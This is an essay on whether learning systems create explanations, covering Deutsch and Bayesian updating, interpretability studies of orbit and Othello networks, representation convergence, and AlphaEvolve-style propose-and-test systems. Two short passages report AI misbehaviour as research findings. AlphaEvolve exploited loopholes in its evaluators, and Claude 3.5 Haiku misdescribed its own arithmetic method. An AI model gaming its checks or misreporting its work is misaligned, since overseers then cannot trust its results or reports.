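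Deutsch has a different argument that does not rely on the theorem. Quantum theory and general relativity contradict each other, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. Yet he has a very high opinion of both, and thinks both are strictly false. A Bayesian can reply that each theory is very probably a good approximation where physicists use it, and that these two claims don't conflict. Deutsch agrees that both are excellent approximations. But a Bayesian who gives this reply concedes that physicists' regard for general relativity is not a probability that it is true. Credences have no role in Deutsch's own account of scientific testing.

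Deutsch accepts some uses of Bayes' rule. A doctor who knows how often travellers catch dengue fever can reasonably ask a patient with a fever whether they have been to the Far East. He objects to treating the growth of general knowledge in the same way.

### Choosing among existing guesses

Deutsch's claim that Bayesian updating can only choose among guesses is about where theories come from. It could be true even if evidence made theories highly probable.

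The search for the asteroid Ceres in 1801 shows how much data can do once somebody has supplied a theory. Giuseppe Piazzi had made 22 observations of it, by Habaraduwa's count, before it disappeared in the glare of the Sun. Carl Friedrich Gauss used Kepler's laws of planetary motion to describe its orbit with six numbers, then adjusted the numbers to fit the observations, which let him predict where Ceres would reappear. The data allowed Gauss to choose one orbit from infinitely many, but he already had Kepler's theory that orbits are ellipses.

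A Bayesian calculation has the same structure. For a list of hypotheses,

P(hᵢ | e) = P(hᵢ) P(e | hᵢ) / Σⱼ P(hⱼ) P(e | hⱼ)

The evidence multiplies each hypothesis's probability by a factor, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero, and one that nobody has listed is never added. Suppose the coin from the bag alternates between heads and tails for twenty tosses. After two tosses, the gambler is certain that the coin is ordinary, because neither of the other two kinds could have produced both results. The remaining tosses cannot change this, however suspicious the pattern looks. The statisticians Gelman and Shalizi (2010) explain in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that if the true hypothesis is missing, updating typically settles on the listed hypotheses that come closest to the data, which may still be badly wrong.

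Adding "something else" to the list doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can say how probable the evidence would be if something else were true. Suppose a scientist gives a theory a probability of 0.9 and "something else" 0.1, and then observes a result to which the theory gave a probability of only 0.01. The theory's probability rises to about 0.99 if something else would have produced that result with probability 0.001, but falls to about 0.15 if that figure is 0.5. The scientist cannot choose between 0.001 and 0.5 without some idea of what the something else might be.

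Physicists faced this difficulty in 1915, when Einstein published general relativity. They had not assigned the theory a probability, so they had to shift some to it from other theories. No observation determined how much to shift, and Bayes' rule does not cover this step. Deutsch is therefore right about updating as people practise it.

### Thomas's fixed hypothesis space

Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, applies the argument to language models. Marcus Thomas, who builds on Popper and Deutsch, compares a language model to a pocket calculator, which contains knowledge but has a fixed set of operations. He writes the model's hypothesis space as

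H(A, V, L) = { p_θ(next token | earlier tokens) : θ ∈ Θ(A) }

Here A is the network's architecture, V is its vocabulary of tokens, L is the maximum length of its input text, and Θ(A) is the set of all possible values of its parameters θ. Each θ gives one way of assigning probabilities to the next token, and H is the set of all these ways.

Training on text, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning all change θ, which moves the model from one member of H to another without adding any members to H. Extra computation at answering time leaves θ unchanged and affects only how the software picks tokens. According to Thomas, H changes only if engineers alter the system, for example by allowing longer texts, adding images or attaching an external memory. He concludes that ordinary training can never correct an error that every member of H shares.

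Thomas also cites the Popper–Miller theorem, which he takes to show that evidence only redistributes belief among possibilities that somebody has already specified. This is true of Bayesian updating, but it follows from the form of Bayes' rule rather than from the theorem, which concerns support. Thomas's argument would be no weaker without the theorem.

Thomas's description of training is accurate, but a fixed space matters only if it leaves something out. Solomonoff's mixture of all programs also has a fixed space, and it contains every computable hypothesis. Thomas counts the choice of a hypothesis space as a conjecture, so he can reply that somebody had to conjecture that space and its weights. But if the space is large enough, somebody has to do this only once. His own definition of AGI also implies a fixed set of possible explanations, shared by all general intelligences, because he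 says that any two of them could in principle recreate each other's explanatory knowledge.

The members of H are also ways of predicting text rather than theories about the world, and a single member can produce texts that state rival theories. A standard language model gives every token a probability above zero, so one fixed setting of θ could in principle produce any text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of 500 tokens, including a clear statement of a theory that nobody has thought of. The model can also write a program for another computer to run, and the program can represent hypotheses that the network itself could not calculate.

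Thomas would answer that a model learns nothing from writing the text unless θ changes, but that is too strict. If a model writes down a theory, tests it, notes why it failed and reads the note before trying again, the error affects its later guesses as long as it has the note. People learn from notebooks in a similar way. Thomas lists external memory among the changes that enlarge H, so he could say that engineers enlarged H when they gave the model a file to write in. But then his argument applies only to a bare network, not to one with a notebook and a computer.

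### Finding a theory and creating one

The possible texts of 500 tokens include nearly every mistake and every truth that fits into that length. In Jorge Luis Borges's 1941 story "The Library of Babel", a library similarly holds every possible book of a certain size. The librarians have the answer to every question that such a book can answer, but they can't use the answers because they can't tell where they are.

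A librarian needs log₂ 10²⁵⁰⁰, or about 8,300, bits of information to pick one text out of 10²⁵⁰⁰. Writing 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes the same amount, because each token is a choice worth about 16.6 bits. Choosing the text is therefore the same task as writing it. A physicist who writes down a new theory has in this sense selected it from all possible texts, but that is no reason to deny that the physicist created it.

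Deutsch's complaint that a method "only chooses" is therefore serious when someone has already written out the candidates, as with the three kinds of coin, but much weaker when a rule merely defines the candidates and nobody has ever looked at them. Saying that Solomonoff's method "already has" general relativity is also misleading. The formula gives that theory a weight, but someone calculating with the formula would have to reach the right program before they could use the theory.

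A practical system has to try some candidates before others, and that order decides whether it ever reaches a good one. Einstein required the laws of physics to take the same form for all observers, however they move, rather than going through theories of gravity by length. This requirement ruled out almost every possible theory before he had to write it down, but he had to think of the requirement too. A creative thinker's ability to invent new reasons for trying one thing before another doesn't show that creating differs in principle from searching, because a program could also change its own order of search. A program that creates theories would have to be good at inventing such reasons, and neither Bayes' rule nor Popper's formula gives instructions for doing so.

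### Gelman and Shalizi's alternative

Gelman and Shalizi accept the limits of updating but continue to use Bayesian methods. They think "the anti-inductivist view is pretty much right" and that most philosophers have misdescribed good Bayesian practice. In their account, a statistician conjectures a model, uses Bayes' rule to work out what follows from the model and the data, and then looks for ways the model fails. The prior is part of the conjecture, so the statistician can test it with the rest of the model, and it does not have to express anyone's beliefs.

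To check a model, the statistician uses it to simulate new data and compares them with the real data. For some chosen feature T of the data, the calculation is

p = Pr(T(simulated data) ≥ T(real data) | real data)

A very small p means that the model would hardly ever produce data like those observed. For the coin that alternated for twenty tosses, let T be the number of times the result changes from one toss to the next, which is 19 in the observed data. The gambler is by now certain that the coin is ordinary, but an ordinary coin would change every time with probability 2⁻¹⁹, or about 1 in 524,000. The check exposes a fault that updating could not, without requiring an alternative theory.

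Gelman and his colleagues worked in this way when they studied how income affects voting in the United States. Their first model was

Pr(votes Republican) = logit⁻¹(aₛ + b x)

where x is the voter's income in five steps from −2 to 2, aₛ is a number for each state s, and logit⁻¹ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Since b is the same everywhere, the model assumes that income matters equally in every state. When the researchers plotted the model against survey answers, it did not fit. They replaced b with a separate bₛ for each state, and found that the gap between rich and poor voters was much wider in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that either model was true. After the 2008 election the new model failed as well, and they had to allow for curves that rise and fall with income.

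In an earlier project, Gelman and Gary King studied what happens when politicians redraw electoral district boundaries. They began with the usual assumption that redrawing shifts the bias towards one party by a constant amount. A graph showed that this assumption was wrong. Redrawing mainly reduced bias, whichever party the bias had favoured. The graph also showed in which direction the model was failing, which helped them think of a better one.

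Some Bayesians reply that anyone willing to consider a new model should have included it from the start. Gelman and Shalizi answer that however many models they think of, they always find they have missed others, and that a prior over everything compatible with their knowledge would be too unwieldy to use. This seems right for people, but an agent with unlimited computing power could avoid the problem by using Solomonoff's mixture.

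They disagree with Popper about refutation. An ordinary coin can alternate twenty times, so the result does not contradict the model as a black swan contradicts "all swans are white". They borrow a standard from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who says that passing a test supports a theory only if the test would probably have exposed an error. They already know that their models are false, and want to find out how. *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019), a collection of reviews, reports that Gelman considers his philosophy underdeveloped. Deutsch could add that the voting model describes a pattern without explaining why income matters more in Mississippi.

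Their examples are still good evidence that Bayesian calculation and Popper's conjecture and criticism can work together. But the statisticians supplied the new models and chose what to check. If T had been the number of heads, the alternating coin would have passed, since an ordinary coin also averages ten heads in twenty tosses. A computer can carry out either check, but somebody first had to think of counting the changes between heads and tails.

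## Whether networks trained to predict acquire explanations

A theory can fit every observation and still be wrong about what would happen if somebody intervened. The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out when observations alone can show what an intervention would do, and his results imply limits on what any system can learn just by watching.

### What watching cannot reveal

Suppose a survey of people's habits gives these proportions:

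| | Sleep well | Sleep badly |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Don't exercise | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Half the population exercises, and 80 per cent of those people sleep well, compared with 20 per cent of the others. Exercise may improve sleep, raising a person's chance of sleeping well from 20 to 80 per cent. Or a good night may give people the energy to exercise. In that case, half the population sleeps well, and this raises their chance of exercising from 20 to 80 per cent. Both explanations lead to exactly the four numbers in the table.

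They disagree about what would happen if a health programme made everyone exercise. Pearl writes do(exercise) for such an intervention, to distinguish it from merely finding out that someone exercises:

| | If exercise improves sleep | If sleep leads to exercise |
|---|---|---|
| P(sleep well, given exercise) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| P(sleep well, given do(exercise)) | 0.8 | 0.5 |

A bigger survey would only measure the same four numbers more accurately. Solomonoff's ideal predictor could predict the survey's results as well as anyone, but the survey would still give it no basis for advising the health programme. Extra assumptions can help. If researchers know that the exercise came before the night's sleep, they can rule out the second explanation, but not a third, that stress prevents both exercise and sleep.

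Thomas uses Pearl's result to argue that no amount of data will give a network everything it needs, and that a larger network does not remove the limit. He adds that someone has to guess which real action counts as do(exercise). For example, ordering people to exercise might also worry them, which might spoil their sleep.

However, language models learn from reports of clinical trials as well as from surveys. In these trials, researchers decide at random who will exercise. A model needs the right number from the lower row of the table to predict the results, so training favours that number. Pearl's limit still holds for passive records of sleep and exercise, but trial reports record interventions.

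A model can also run experiments if developers connect it to a computer or a laboratory. In 2023 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues showed that an artificial agent trained only to imitate an expert's experiments could later use its own experiments to discover causal connections absent from its training data.

These are good replies to the claim that training on text can yield only correlations. But the model then depends on experiments people have already thought of, or on its own ability to devise a useful one. Some experiments are also impossible. Newton's theory predicts what would happen if somebody pushed a planet, though nobody in his day could do it.

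### The orbit study

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits also learns Newtonian mechanics. They simulated ten million solar systems with one to ten planets each and recorded the positions at intervals of a week or six months. They converted the positions into tokens by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position.

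The network predicted orbits very well. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the planet's last position, and 100 steps ahead it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

Kepler also predicted orbits well by fitting ellipses, without knowing about gravitational forces. To find out which kind of knowledge the network had, Vafa and colleagues examined its inductive bias, which is how it tends to extrapolate from a few examples. In Newton's theory, a planet's next position depends on its current state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A network that relied on Newton's theory should therefore treat two planets alike if their states are alike.

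The researchers made 100 small datasets of 100 examples each, in which the quantity to predict was a simple function of the state. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each dataset and compared the copies' predictions for other orbits with those of a reference model that received the true state. When the possible states are finite in number and the answers are yes or no, this comparison reduces to two measures:

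respecting state = P(same answer | same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

A network needs to do well on both measures, because one that always gave the same answer would treat identical states alike but never tell different states apart. For orbits, the researchers used a version of the measures that compares distances between predictions. The network often made similar predictions for planets in very different states, and different predictions for planets in very similar states.

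They then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on a planet. For the main test, they used about 9,000 systems with one planet each, plus two known forces from each of 1,000 test systems. Software for symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, looked for the law behind the network's predictions. With m₁ and m₂ as the masses and r as the distance between them, the results for three of the five samples were:

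Newton's law: F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

first sample: F ∝ (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂)

second sample: F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

fourth sample: F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

The other two formulas were just as strange. When the researchers gave a simple reference model the true states, the same software recovered Newton's law from that model's predictions in all five samples.

Asking the network for forces was largely fair, because it had two known forces from each test system. The positions alone don't determine the force, since a planet's mass hardly affects its orbit. But the masses are constant within a system, so anyone who guessed that force falls with the square of the distance could multiply a known force by r² and work out all the others. The network had enough information but did not extrapolate that way.

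Vafa and colleagues also gave a smaller version of the problem to three language models from mid-2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, but called the forces only "outcomes". Most of the models' predictions were poor. Newton's law was certainly in their training text, so they failed to recognise that it applied. The test covered only five solar systems and models that developers have since replaced, so it is weak evidence about language models in general.

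According to MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa concluded that even for basic mechanics "there seems to be a long way to go".

### Two criticisms of the orbit study

Fine-tuning changes a network's parameters, so it can destroy what the network had learned. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment but left the network unchanged. They trained a linear probe, which estimates a quantity as a weighted sum of the network's activations, the numbers its units produce while processing an input. Across 50 test sets from outside the training range, the probe's estimates of the force had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values, compared with 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned network. A linear probe on the raw positions reached 0.45, so the network had already done much of the computation needed to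 estimate the force.

Internò and colleagues also found a likely cause. In their copy of the fine-tuning data, every star had the same mass, while star masses had varied widely in the original training data. Fine-tuning on this narrow sample weakened the network's encoding of speed and distance but left its encoding of mass intact.

This is a serious objection to the test in which Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on our solar system. It applies less clearly to the test that produced the five strange laws, for which they describe drawing star masses from 0.5 to 5 times the Sun's. The formula that Internò and colleagues extracted from their probe is also only approximate, with a 1/r² term plus a leftover function of distance and mass. Internò and colleagues already knew which quantity to look for, and they did not test whether the network used it to predict orbits.

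Their results for an exploding star show that fine-tuning can also overstate what a network had learned before the test. The networks had failed to predict the explosion, and the best correlation from a linear probe was about 0.2. After fine-tuning, the correlation rose to 0.71 because the network had learned the answer during the test.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the original network's failure to the way it received its data. Each of the 7,000 steps along a coordinate began as an unrelated token, so the network had to learn that step 3,000 is next to step 3,001. It learned this imperfectly. The best linear estimate of a coordinate from the token's representation accounted for only 86 per cent of the variation, which makes distances, and therefore forces, hard to compute.

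Liu and colleagues gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, with some random noise added during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions a network could use. In Newton's theory, if the time step Δt is short, the current position x and the previous one are enough:

next position ≈ 2x − previous position − (GM x / |x|³) Δt²

The last term comes from the force. A network given only two past positions became roughly Newtonian, in that a linear probe recovered the force from it almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999, where 1 is perfect). A network given 100 positions became roughly Keplerian, with the probe recovering the force less well (about 0.9) but the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (about 0.998).

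The Keplerian networks also predicted better, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. This counts against the view that good prediction leads to explanation by itself, since training for accuracy alone would have favoured the ellipse. Liu and colleagues got the force by restricting the network to two positions, and they knew to do this because Newton's law has that form. A defender of the prediction view can answer that the networks were trained only on idealised orbits, which ellipses describe fully. Comets passing close to planets, or three stars of similar mass, do not follow ellipses, so training on their paths might lead a network to compute forces.

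### Othello and clock arithmetic

Probes show what information researchers can extract from a network. To test whether the network uses that information, they change its activations and observe the effect on its output.

The best-known early example is a network that plays Othello, a board game in which players place discs on 64 squares and flip their opponent's. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. They never gave it the board or the rules. Probes trained on its activations could nevertheless identify which discs were on which squares with few errors. The researchers then altered the activations so that the probe's output for one disc switched to the opposite colour. The network's predicted moves changed to ones that were legal on the altered board, even when no sequence of legal moves could have produced that board.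 In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe was enough if it classified discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white.

So the network used a representation of the board to choose moves. But Vafa and colleagues found that networks trained on Othello tended to confuse different boards that allow the same next moves. When they fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the predicted board often had wrong discs but still implied exactly the right legal moves. Training on prediction rewards a network for distinguishing two boards only if the difference affects the game. In Othello it usually does eventually, but apparently this training signal was too weak to make the networks track the whole board accurately.

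In another study from 2023, Nanda and colleagues identified a complete algorithm in a small transformer they had trained to add numbers modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. The training data contained 30 per cent of the possible sums. The network first memorised these and, much later in training, began to get the others right.

By then it represented each number a as an angle wa on a circle, for a handful of different values of w, and combined the angles using identities such as

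cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

For each possible answer c to a + b, the network then computed cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct sum. The network failed when the researchers removed the few frequencies w that the algorithm needed, but did as well as before or slightly better when they removed the others. This is strong evidence that training to predict can replace memorised answers with a method. The method works on sums the network had never seen, but only modulo 113.

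### Interventions on language models

In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that three medium-sized language models represent whole numbers along a helix and add them by combining angles, much like Nanda's small network. Replacing the models' activations for a number with values calculated from a fitted helix preserved much of their preference for the correct sum.

Also in 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". They found a group of activations that represented Texas, although nobody had mentioned that state. When they replaced this group with the one for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". At least in this case, therefore, the model had worked out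 the state first and used it to find the capital.

In another experiment, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it wrote the second line, its activations represented the line's final word, "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led sensibly to "green". The model represented a word several tokens ahead and used it to construct the line, although it was originally trained to predict one token at a time.

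The model's account of its own methods was less reliable. To add 36 and 59, it estimated the total along one path and worked out the last digit along another. When the researchers asked how it had done this, its answer explained the method schoolchildren learn, carrying the one, which it had not used. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so these examples show what the model sometimes does.

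The results of these interventions are hard to account for if language models are merely tables of word frequencies. Deutsch's claim is harder to test this way, because knowing that Dallas is in Texas doesn't explain why anything happens.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that different networks, trained on different data, are coming to represent things in the same way. They compared models of images with models of text and found that the larger the models were, the more closely they matched in which things they represented as similar. A natural explanation would be that the networks have all found the structure of the world. The paper suggests that they are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and names the hypothesis after Plato's theory that the things people see are shadows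 of ideal forms.

Their mathematical argument concerns how often events occur together. For two events a and b, the pointwise mutual information is

PMI(a, b) = log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

which is positive if they coincide more often than chance would produce. If every event had exactly one picture and exactly one caption, the table of these values would be the same for pictures as for captions. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) identifies this shared table as what Huh and colleagues mean by a model of the world, and rejects their Platonic reading.

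For the survey of sleep and exercise, such a table would give exercising and sleeping well a value of log₂(0.4 / 0.25), or about 0.68, whichever causes the other. Two networks could therefore agree perfectly on this number without containing any information about which causes which. Thomas makes the same objection to the hypothesis. It succeeds against the strong reading, in which the shared representation would be enough to answer any question about the world, but Huh and colleagues could still be right that networks converge.

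Later tests have found less convergence to explain. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) shows that similarity scores rise by chance when networks have more units, or when researchers compare many pairs of layers and report the highest score. It corrects for this by repeatedly shuffling the items in one network to measure how high the scores go by chance. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remained.

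*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. Two metro maps can agree in the same way, showing the same stations next to each other but at different distances. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* adds that the researchers behind the original hypothesis welcomed the correction.

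Even the agreement about neighbours depends on the size of the test set. *Back Into Plato's Cave* reports that it falls substantially when the number of items grows from about a thousand to millions. In a set of a thousand pictures, a beagle's nearest neighbour may be any other dog, so two models can easily match. A set of millions contains many beagles, so the models match only if they represent much finer details in similar ways. A lower score is expected on this harder test, but the drop does suggest that the models' representations are alike only at a coarse level. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that such studies disagree partly because some of their measures require a much stricter kind of agreement than others.

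*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that some of the alignment may come from accidental correlations, which become more numerous as models grow. Experiments with a known world avoid part of this problem, because researchers can compare the network's representation with the truth. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, took the coordinates of 5,075 real cities and trained networks to answer questions about them, such as how far apart two cities are or what angle three cities form. The networks received only code numbers for the cities, never the coordinates.

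Networks trained on one type of question arranged the cities in very different ways. Those trained on two or three types arranged them much more similarly, even when they shared no type of question. A network trained on all seven produced a recognisable world map. This supports one mechanism that Huh and colleagues propose, that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. However, every task in Park's experiment relied on the same coordinates, and he tested only one kind of network.

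### Encoding, using and applying

In *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, David Bau, who studies the insides of neural networks at Northeastern University, told Mounk that many questions about a network come down to what information it contains and what information it uses. Deutsch's theory also requires asking whether the network can apply that information to new problems, because an explanation with reach solves problems that nobody had in mind when they created it. A network may encode a variable and use it for the task it learned, but still be unable to apply it to a new task.

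Park tested this on the network that had learned all seven types of question. He added 100 imaginary cities in the Atlantic, which he called Atlantis, to its world, fine-tuned it mainly on one type of question about them, and then tested it on the others. A person who had used distances to work out where a city was could also calculate angles. After fine-tuning on angles, the network got much better at the other types of question about the new cities. After fine-tuning on distances, it could answer only distance questions about them, although it had a good map of the old cities.

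Vafa and colleagues' Othello results are more favourable than their main conclusion suggests. They fine-tuned networks to decide whether black or white had more discs on the board, a question that was not part of the original training. A transformer with no earlier training was right 75 per cent of the time, and one already trained to predict moves was right 96 per cent of the time. Learning to predict moves had therefore given the network something it could apply to a different question about the same game.

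| Variable | Encoded? | Used for the original task? | Applied to a new problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discs on an Othello board | Yes, by probes | Yes, by Li's interventions | Partly, with fine-tuning |
| Angles in modular addition | Yes | Yes, by removing frequencies | Only to unseen sums of the same kind |
| Force on a planet | Approximately, by Internò and colleagues' probe | Nobody has shown this | No, in Vafa and colleagues' tests |
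| The state containing Dallas | Yes | Yes, by swapping in California | Not tested |
| Positions of cities | Yes, by Park's probes | Not tested by intervention | Depends on the type of question |

Robots and game-playing programs sometimes plan with a learned world model that works on a compressed description of the situation. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) proposes a strict test for them. If s is the true situation, a is an action and E compresses the situation, a faithful model should satisfy

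E(what really follows from s and a) = what the model computes from E(s) and a

The compressed description must also preserve the true state. None of the leading systems in the study solved its task by modelling the environment faithfully in this sense, though some earned high rewards. A high score on the original task is therefore poor evidence that a system models its environment accurately.

Some language models can apply what they infer more widely. In 2024 Johannes Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code name. Without any worked examples or written reasoning, the model could then identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it. The model already had extensive knowledge about Paris, so it only had to connect the code name to that knowledge, whereas Park's network had to incorporate new cities.

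Language models also solve physics problems that nobody has set before, which is good evidence that they can apply Newton's theory to new cases. But their training text included the theory. The orbit networks were trained only on the planets' positions, and they came closest to Newton's theory when researchers who already knew it designed the training around it.

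## Programs that propose ideas and test them

A network that has only learned to predict can still supply guesses for another program to test. Several groups have built such systems since 2022. Some follow Popper's cycle quite closely, with one component proposing ideas and another looking for errors in them.

### Explanatory Learning

In *Explanatory Learning* (2022), Norelli, Mariani and colleagues based their system directly on Popper. They took from Deutsch the idea that a learner should keep or reject a conjecture as a whole instead of adjusting it to fit each new observation.

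They tested the system in Odeen, an artificial world they adapted from a board game. Each object is a row of six places. A place is either empty or holds a red or blue square or a red or blue pyramid pointing up or down, which gives seven options per place and 7⁶ = 117,649 possible rows. Each row is labelled by whether it obeys a secret rule, such as "at least one square at the right of a red pyramid". The player sees 32 labelled rows and has to label 1,176 new ones.

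The system consists of two transformers, which the researchers trained separately on 1,438 games with known rules. The conjecture generator reads labelled rows and writes a rule as a string of words. The interpreter reads a rule and a row, and decides whether the row obeys the rule. Nobody told either network what the words meant. In a new game, the system works as follows:

1. The generator writes 300 conjectures about the 32 labelled rows.
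2. The interpreter applies each conjecture to all 32 rows.
3. The system keeps the conjecture that gives the most correct labels.
4. The interpreter uses that conjecture to label the new rows.

For comparison, the researchers trained two networks of similar size and design to predict the labels directly. One also learned to write out the rule. All three systems then played 1,132 games whose rules had not appeared in training in any wording. In the table, a system "matched" a rule if its labels were closer to that rule's labels than to those of any other rule in the language.

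| System | Correct labels | Matched the rule | Wrote a correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture and test | 98.0% | 77.7% | 73.7% |
| Prediction, with written rule | 90.5% | 22.5% | 3.5% |
| Prediction only | 89.8% | 15.6% | Not applicable |

The predictive networks got about nine labels in ten right but seldom matched the rule that accounted for the data. The conjecturing system handled new combinations of words better. The training rules included "exactly one" and "at least two" but never "exactly two". The conjecturing system matched 40 per cent of the 72 test rules containing "exactly two", while one predictive network matched 4 per cent and the other matched none.

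The conjecture with the most correct labels may still contradict one of the rows, so keeping it is not quite Popper's method. The researchers also tried a stricter version that dropped any conjecture after a single failure. It found 861 rules, only 19 fewer than before, and gave no answer in the other 271 games.

Guessing and testing beat direct prediction in Odeen, but the system needed many solved games to learn from. When the researchers trained it on 500 rules instead of 1,438, it matched only 32 per cent of the test rules. The researchers also supplied the grammar, and every answer was among the 24,794 rules it allowed, few enough for a computer to try them all. A rule in Odeen specifies which rows belong together but does not explain why.

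In 2023 Linlu Qiu and colleagues used large language models to conjecture rules for several kinds of puzzle. The models proposed good rules, especially when ordinary software tested them and discarded the bad ones, but they often failed to apply rules they had just proposed. In Odeen, the learned interpreter had done slightly better than a hand-written one because it could make sense of ungrammatical conjectures such as "at least one pointing up". The best-known later systems have nevertheless left the testing to ordinary software.

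### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues described in *Nature*, uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite one function in a program. One task was to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions in each direction, with no three on a line. In eight dimensions, the largest set mathematicians had found had 496 points. FunSearch wrote a short program that finds a set of 512. Because FunSearch produces programs rather than lists of points, people could read how it built its sets. In a related problem, the researchers noticed an unexpected symmetry in one of the programs and improved a bound further by searching only for sets with that symmetry.

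AlphaEvolve, which followed in 2025, can change whole programs. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a user has to give it a description of the problem and an initial program, which is typically a naive solution. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which the mathematician Terence Tao co-wrote, adds that the user typically provides the evaluator as well. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the cycle that follows:

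1. The system takes programs from its database and puts them into a prompt.
2. A language model suggests changes to the code.
3. The system runs the changed programs, and the evaluator scores them.
4. The best correct programs go back into the database, and the cycle starts again.

If the system kept only the top scorers, the database could fill up with near-copies of one program. To avoid this, it lets several populations evolve separately, or keeps the best program of each kind, such as the best of each length. The language model's changes are not blind in Campbell's sense, because it was trained on a lot of human code.

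AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The schoolbook method takes 4³ = 64 multiplications of one number by another. In 1969 Volker Strassen found how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. Anyone who treats a 4 × 4 matrix as a 2 × 2 matrix of smaller blocks can use his method twice, which takes

7 × 7 = 49 multiplications

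AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 multiplications, for matrices of complex numbers. It did this by evolving a program that searches for such methods numerically. The evaluator scored each version of the program by the smallest number of multiplications for which it found an exact solution.

One multiplication in 49 sounds trivial, but the entries of a matrix can themselves be matrices, so the saving grows with size. A 1,024 × 1,024 matrix divides into 4 × 4 blocks five times over, and

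48⁵ / 49⁵ ≈ 0.90

which means about 10 per cent fewer multiplications. Anyone can check the method by multiplying out the terms. Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic soon derived a version that does not need complex numbers. Andreas Rosowski had published a method with only 46 multiplications in 2019, but it requires that a × b equal b × a for the entries. That is false of blocks, so nobody can apply his method repeatedly in this way, and AlphaEvolve's result was new.

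Alexander Novikov and colleagues built AlphaEvolve and tested it on more than 50 mathematical problems. They reported that it matched the best known answer on about 75 per cent and beat it on about 20 per cent. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) also lists practical uses, such as scheduling work in data centres and designing circuits. The method does not depend on Google's own software, since *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that equals or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

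The evaluator is the weak point. Tao and his co-authors tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and found that it sometimes exploited loopholes in the evaluator. If an evaluator tested a condition only at certain points, for instance, the system could find an object that satisfied the condition only at those points. A person then had to notice the fault and write a better evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards guided AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Much of the criticism, in Popper's sense, therefore came from people, who realised that they had asked the program for the wrong thing.

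### Hypotheses in biology

No program can score a new hypothesis about bacteria the way AlphaEvolve's evaluators score code. Google's AI co-scientist, which Juraj Gottweis and colleagues described in February 2025, uses a language model as the critic too. A scientist states a research goal in ordinary words. One agent, a copy of the model with its own instructions, proposes hypotheses based on the literature. Another reviews them for errors, novelty and testability. A third holds a tournament in which two hypotheses at a time meet in a simulated debate and the model picks a winner. Each hypothesis has a rating R, as chess players do, and

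expected score of A against B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

so a hypothesis rated 1,400 should beat one rated 1,200 about 76 per cent of the time. Other agents combine and revise the leading hypotheses, and pass recurring criticisms on to the next round.

This process criticizes hypotheses through argument and comparison with rivals, which most such systems don't do. But the same underlying model generates and judges the hypotheses, so both steps may share a mistake, and a high rating means only that the model ranked a hypothesis above its rivals.

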